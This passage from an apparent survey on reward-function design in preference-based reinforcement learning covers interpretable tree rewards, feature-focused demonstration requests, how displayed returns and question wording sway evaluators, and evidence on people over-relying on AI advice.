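The bars need some caution when the reward function is under review, because they show the agent's predictions, which can be wrong if the agent hasn't trained for long enough. An agent driving a car might predict little hard braking and then brake hard at every junction. For recorded trajectories, adding up the rewards that each feature actually produced is safer and needs no trained agent.

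### Reward functions in the form of a tree

Bars require a reward function with separate parts, but algorithms that learn from people's comparisons usually produce a neural network, which has no parts that a person can read. The algorithm in Bewley and Lecue's *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2022) produces a decision tree instead. Each branch tests a condition, such as whether the agent is within a certain distance of the goal. The results determine which leaf each step falls into, and the leaf sets the reward for that step. A trajectory's return is the sum of each leaf's reward multiplied by the number of steps spent in that leaf.

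The algorithm builds the tree in four stages:

1. It estimates the quality of each trajectory from people's comparisons.
2. It spreads each trajectory's quality evenly over its steps, because it can't know which steps made people like it.
3. It keeps splitting leaves where this best separates good steps from bad ones.
4. It removes splits again, weighing how well the tree predicts the comparisons against how many leaves it has.

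In one test, a simulated car had to drive to a goal. The algorithm learned a reward function from comparisons in a survey of 62 people, but cars trained on it sometimes reached the goal and sometimes made no attempt to. Bewley and Lecue found the reason in the reward function's tree, which had eight leaves. The two leaves closest to the goal correctly gave positive rewards. Further away, the tree penalised the car for leaving a narrow corridor around its starting position, and inside the corridor it rewarded the car for facing away from the goal.

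Two episodes from late in training show the effect. The returns below come from multiplying the steps by the rewards in the tree.

| Episode | Steps in each leaf | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 104 at the goal (0.613 each), 39 near it (0.047 each), 57 further away (−0.050 each) | 62.7 |
| 975 | 200 in the corridor, facing away from the goal (0.254 each) | 50.8 |

Both episodes were among the top 10% by learned reward. The second car drove straight ahead for the whole episode with the goal behind it, yet its total was only slightly lower than the first car's.

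The strange rewards came from the example trajectories. The car always started facing right, so it reached the goal most easily when the goal was also to the right. In most of the successful trajectories, it drove straight ahead and stayed in the corridor. Because the algorithm spreads credit evenly over a trajectory, it counted staying in the corridor as part of what people liked. Bewley and Lecue conclude that a more balanced set of trajectories or a different starting position would prevent this. A clip of the second car would have shown that something was wrong, but not that the reward function rewarded the car for facing the wrong way.

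A tree can also show that a rule is too crude. In one Lunar Lander run, the learned function gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any vertical speed, and the agent learned to descend too fast and crash. A reader could have spotted the fault by noticing that speed made no difference to the reward near the ground. When the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, the function penalised fast descents and the landings became softer.

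In these case studies, the people who built the method explained its failures. They knew the simulations well and already knew that the car had gone wrong. These examples don't show that a practitioner given only the tree would find the fault, or find it faster than with a list of weights. The trees in the two detailed case studies had eight and nine leaves, and a task with dozens of relevant measurements could need many more.

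### Naming the uncertain feature

A single sentence is much quicker to read than a tree. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns a reward function from demonstrations. A person moves the arm by hand to show it how to carry a mug of coffee across a table. If the distance between the mug and a laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the demonstrations alone don't show whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was concentrating on keeping the mug upright.

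The method looks for features that vary more in a person's demonstrations than they would if the person had been paying attention to them. It judges this by comparison with simulated demonstrations, then asks for more demonstrations that focus on the features the person most likely neglected. In simulations with up to five extra demonstrations, this generally recovered the intended reward function better than asking about randomly chosen features.

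Twelve people then each tried three versions of the request with a real arm. They all knew that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. In one version, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first performed a rollout based on the reward function it had learned so far. In the third, people heard a sentence naming the feature the robot was uncertain about. The neglected features were distance from a person and distance from the laptop, and people gave three demonstrations each time.

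Merker and colleagues added these demonstrations to a fixed initial set, learned a new reward function, and measured the quality of the trajectories it ranked highest. As a fraction of the range between the worst and best trajectories, the average change in quality was −0.018 without guidance, −0.016 after a rollout and 0.021 after the sentence. The sentence did significantly better than both alternatives (p < 0.001), but the gain was only about 2% of the range.

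The design favoured the sentence, which always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen which one the initial demonstrations neglected. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the method picks the wrong feature and directs people's attention to something that was already fine.

After the sentence, the learning algorithm also gave the new demonstrations a high weight for the named feature and a low weight for the others. After a rollout or no guidance, it weighted all features equally. Merker and colleagues argue that the special weighting is justified only when people have heard which feature to focus on. This is reasonable for a working system, but it means the main comparison combines the sentence's effect on people with the weighting's effect on the algorithm.

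An additional analysis separated the effect of the sentence from that of the special weighting. Without the weighting, the demonstrations given after the sentence produced a change of −0.017, about the same as no guidance. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three versions, the one with the sentence still did slightly better, but the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). The benefit therefore came largely from giving the algorithm information about what a demonstration was about. With 12 people, the analysis could have missed a small benefit from the sentence alone.

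After hearing the sentence, people overwhelmingly reported focusing on the feature it named, and their demonstrations varied more in the other features. After watching the robot act on the learned reward function, they often misidentified which feature it had neglected, even though they knew all four aims. This matters to anyone who judges a reward function from footage.

Even so, people didn't clearly prefer the sentence. Five chose it as their favourite, five chose the rollout and two chose no guidance. One person who preferred the rollout found it easier to make the smallest possible change to a path the robot had already shown. Average workload was 25.6 with the sentence and about 28 with each alternative, not a significant difference. The physical work of guiding the arm was the same in every version, so a sentence could do little to reduce the overall workload.

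People also can't tell from a feature's name what to do about it. When they heard that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some moved the arm as far from the laptop as they could. Others demonstrated a safe working distance and kept the arm closer to the laptop than in the other versions. The average distance hardly changed, but it varied more between people. Similarly, an evaluator who reads that the crash penalty is doubtful would not know whether to raise or lower it. Merker and colleagues suggest showing the intended behaviour alongside the feature's name.

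## How displayed reward values change evaluators' preferences

An alignment score compares a reward function with a person's preferences, so the person must form those preferences independently of it. In the driving example, the original reward function has a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) of 0.67 because it ranks the risky car above the parked one. If the person had seen the expected returns of 4 and 0 beside the clips and ranked the cars to match, the TAC would have been 1. The reward function would still allow too many crashes, but the score would not show this.

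The two small experiments with TAC avoided this problem because participants worked from existing preferences. In ordinary work, the same person might compare clips and adjust weights on one screen while seeing the current returns.

### Two numbers for the same segment

People often compare short segments of trajectories, which are quicker to watch than whole ones. A designer could show either of two numbers beside a segment. Partial return is the sum of the rewards within it. Regret is how far the segment falls short of the best available behaviour. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting,

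regret = best return from the first state − (partial return + best return from the last state).

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each move, gets 1 back if it lands on a coin, and earns 50 for the move that reaches its destination. It starts five moves away, so its best possible return is 50 − 4 = 46.

| Segment | Partial return | Best return from the last state | Sum | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
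| A: three moves the wrong way, the last onto a coin | −2 | 43 | 41 | 5 |
| B: three moves towards the destination | −3 | 49 | 46 | 0 |

A has the higher partial return because of the coin, and B has the lower regret because the van wastes no moves. A preference model usually calculates the probability that someone prefers A to B as 1 / (1 + e^−(x_A − x_B)), where x is either the partial return or the regret with its sign reversed. The model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time if x is partial return, and B more than 99% of the time if x is based on regret.

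Partial return sometimes gives no guidance on which segment is better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes two segments that both have a partial return of −2, although one shows better decisions and the researchers expect most readers to prefer it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) introduced the regret model and found that it described people's choices better than partial return did.

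When luck plays no part, the two numbers always agree on complete trips from the same starting point, because nothing follows the last state. When luck matters, they can disagree. For example, a winning lottery ticket has a higher return than a losing one, even though buying either was a poor decision.

### Three ways to shift people's answers

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could lead people to judge by one number or the other. Their participants learned the rewards of a delivery game like the one above, which also had sheep that cost 50 points and ended the trip. The participants then chose between pairs of paths, most of them three moves long. The researchers tried three interventions:

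- They displayed each path's partial return or regret during the comparisons.
- They trained people to calculate one of these numbers and choose by it.
- They changed only the wording of the question.

The table shows how often people chose the path with the higher partial return or the lower regret, depending on which number the researchers were promoting.

| Intervention | Promoted number | People (intervention / control) | Matching choices, control | Matching choices, intervention |
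|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
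| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The two slight decreases were not statistically significant, but all the increases were. The tests treated every answer as independent, even though the smaller groups had only nine or ten people each, so the results are less certain than they look. In every control group, people's choices already matched regret more often than partial return, so agreement with regret had less room to increase.

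The display experiment is the most relevant to designing a screen for evaluators. All three groups had seen both numbers while practising, and nobody told them to use the numbers when choosing. Showing the numbers beside the paths was apparently enough to change many answers.

Part of that change may be due to the groups judging different mixtures of pairs. One path ended early in about 46% of the pairs for the partial-return group and 41% for the regret group, but 21% for the control group. Such pairs are often easy to judge, since a path that reaches the destination is usually better by either measure. In the training experiment, every group judged the same 500 pairs, and the increase for partial return was still about 22 points.

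During training, people practised with feedback. In the real comparisons, the partial-return group had to say which path had the highest "score so far", so their answers show that they could apply a rule, which is different from preferring the path. The rule for partial return carried over to a game with a spaceship and different rewards, but the rule for regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out, as the regret group found it harder to stay focused.

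The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers towards partial return, but asking which reflected "better decision-making" had little effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to make people consider expected outcomes moved their answers significantly towards regret instead. A designer can't assume that a new wording will have the intended effect.

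### The effect on learned reward functions

The researchers also checked whether the changed answers led to better reward functions. They divided each group's answers into training sets of various sizes, used an algorithm to learn a reward function from each set, and calculated the best policy under that function. They counted a policy as near-optimal if it achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random driving, as measured by the true rewards.

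Showing people either number generally led to near-optimal policies more often, as long as the algorithm assumed people had used that number. Both new questions in the original game and training people to use regret also helped. Training before a different game helped for both numbers, although it had not moved people's answers towards regret. The researchers judged these effects from graphs and did not test them statistically.

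In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, training people to use partial return in the original game made the learned reward functions worse, although they write in their conclusion that all the training improved them.

The result was probably poor because comparing the partial returns of equally long paths can't reveal a constant added to every move. If each move earned 2 points more, people using partial return would still choose A over B, but the van could collect more by driving around forever than by reaching its destination. The randomly generated pairs probably contained too few paths that ended early at the destination to expose this error. When the researchers added 50 such pairs, with answers calculated by computer, near-optimal policies became more common for every group. Getting people to answer as the algorithm expects therefore has limited use if the comparisons they see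 don't expose such errors.

### A changed answer or a changed preference

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that an algorithm has to assume something about how people choose, and that people's real choices will never fit that assumption perfectly. Guiding people towards the assumption makes their choices easier to interpret. Suppose someone chooses segment B because it makes progress. The rewards in A and B differ only by the coin, so an algorithm that assumes partial return will treat this choice as evidence that coins are bad. If the person and the algorithm both use regret, the algorithm doesn't make this mistake.

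The researchers wanted to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They therefore taught everyone the same rewards and excluded people who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. The exclusions removed 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment, so the results describe people who understood the rewards unusually well.

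They also considered whether the interventions had simply taught people more about the rewards. If so, the answers of the group that understood the rewards best should have matched both preference models best. Instead, in the three main experiments, each model best fitted the answers of the group guided towards it. This is good evidence that the interventions did more than improve understanding, though they may have improved that too. The partial-return model also fitted the answers of people trained to use regret somewhat better than those of untrained people, perhaps because the training made them more careful.

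This design can't show whether an intervention changes what people want, because the participants were applying someone else's rewards. In a survey after the training, people who had learned to choose the path with the higher partial return gave a rating of 4.2 out of 7 for how often they agreed that it was better, compared with 6.3 for those taught regret. About three quarters of the partial-return group's choices still followed the rule, so some people in that group were probably giving answers they didn't believe. That supports the claim that training changed only what people expressed, but it is also a reason not to treat their answers as what they want.

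In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often have no settled preference until somebody asks, and then form one from whatever the question brings to mind. Their evidence comes from ratings of prompts and answers for language models. In one dataset, the same people rated the harmfulness of three pairs of prompts that differed in wording but not in meaning. Nearly 17% of these paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version.

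Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one option is clearly better. An evaluator who sees a car hit a pedestrian is unlikely to need a number to form an opinion. It is harder to judge whether a lane change was considerate, so a displayed return could influence the evaluator's answer, and high agreement would then partly reflect the display.

The proposed consistency tests could be adapted to check whether evaluators are copying the displayed returns. An evaluator could judge some pairs twice, once with the returns shown and once without. Repeating the question with the same returns on screen would not be enough, because someone who copies them will give the same answer each time.

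### When the displayed number is wrong

In the display experiment, the numbers came from the true reward function, so following them was sensible, but an evaluator judging a new reward function sees numbers from a function that may be wrong. Researchers don't seem to have published a reward-design experiment that gives some participants a misleading score. In the 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues, participants chose almost perfectly with a TAC score, but the score came from the task's success measure, so following it blindly would have worked well.

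Studies of AI advice show how wrong answers can affect the people who see them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by a language model. An AI assistant searched the web, selected evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a judgement with a confidence score. Separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of this output. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

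People without assistance were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the assistant judged correctly and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Seeing the assistant's evidence, reasoning and judgement raised their accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score didn't prevent this drop. People who saw only the judgement and the confidence score also relied too much on wrong judgements.

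*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a milder pattern on 122 items where an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and did not significantly change it when the model was wrong. Even so, people who directly saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

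Over-reliance could be more likely when people judge reward functions than in these tasks, because a practitioner may have to train an agent to find out whether a score was misleading, whereas a fact-checker can look for another source. But it could also be less likely, because practitioners have more expertise than most people recruited online and can learn how TAC works.

### Remedies for over-reliance

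One remedy is to have evaluators record a judgement before they see the number. Jain and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) as evidence that making people decide before they see AI advice can reduce over-reliance on it. For a reward function, the domain expert should compare the clips before seeing any returns. The practitioner can then choose between the candidate functions before seeing their scores. If the score contradicts that choice, the practitioner has a reason to look at the clips again. The evidence for having the practitioner choose first comes from research on AI advice, not on reward design.

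Displayed reward values may keep influencing evaluators after they are hidden. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), three experts saw suggested labels while labelling texts and two did not. After the suggestions stopped, the three experts' bias towards the suggested labels faded in one subject area but persisted in the other. Five people are too few to show how common this is.

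Another remedy is to show evidence without a verdict. In the fact-checking study, search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right, and did not lower it when the assistant was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without assistance). By analogy, a reward function's evaluators might see clips of the pairs on which it disagrees with the expert. Jain and colleagues also showed people two opposing arguments from the assistant, which avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the assistant was right.

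Warnings are a weaker safeguard. The fact-checkers saw several warnings that the assistant could mislead them, and many still followed it too readily. The experiment had no group without warnings, so the warnings may have helped somewhat. Experience with faulty suggestions may not be enough either. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI system had suggested for tables of emissions data. The accuracy of the suggestions on the first three screens did not affect how people handled suggestions on the next seven. People with more negative attitudes to AI were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors, although they also changed more labels that were already right.

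The best form of assistance can also change as people improve. Jain and colleagues later tested more practised fact-checkers from the same pool, whose unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, showing them evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the assistant's full output, including its judgement and confidence, made them less accurate than they were without assistance.
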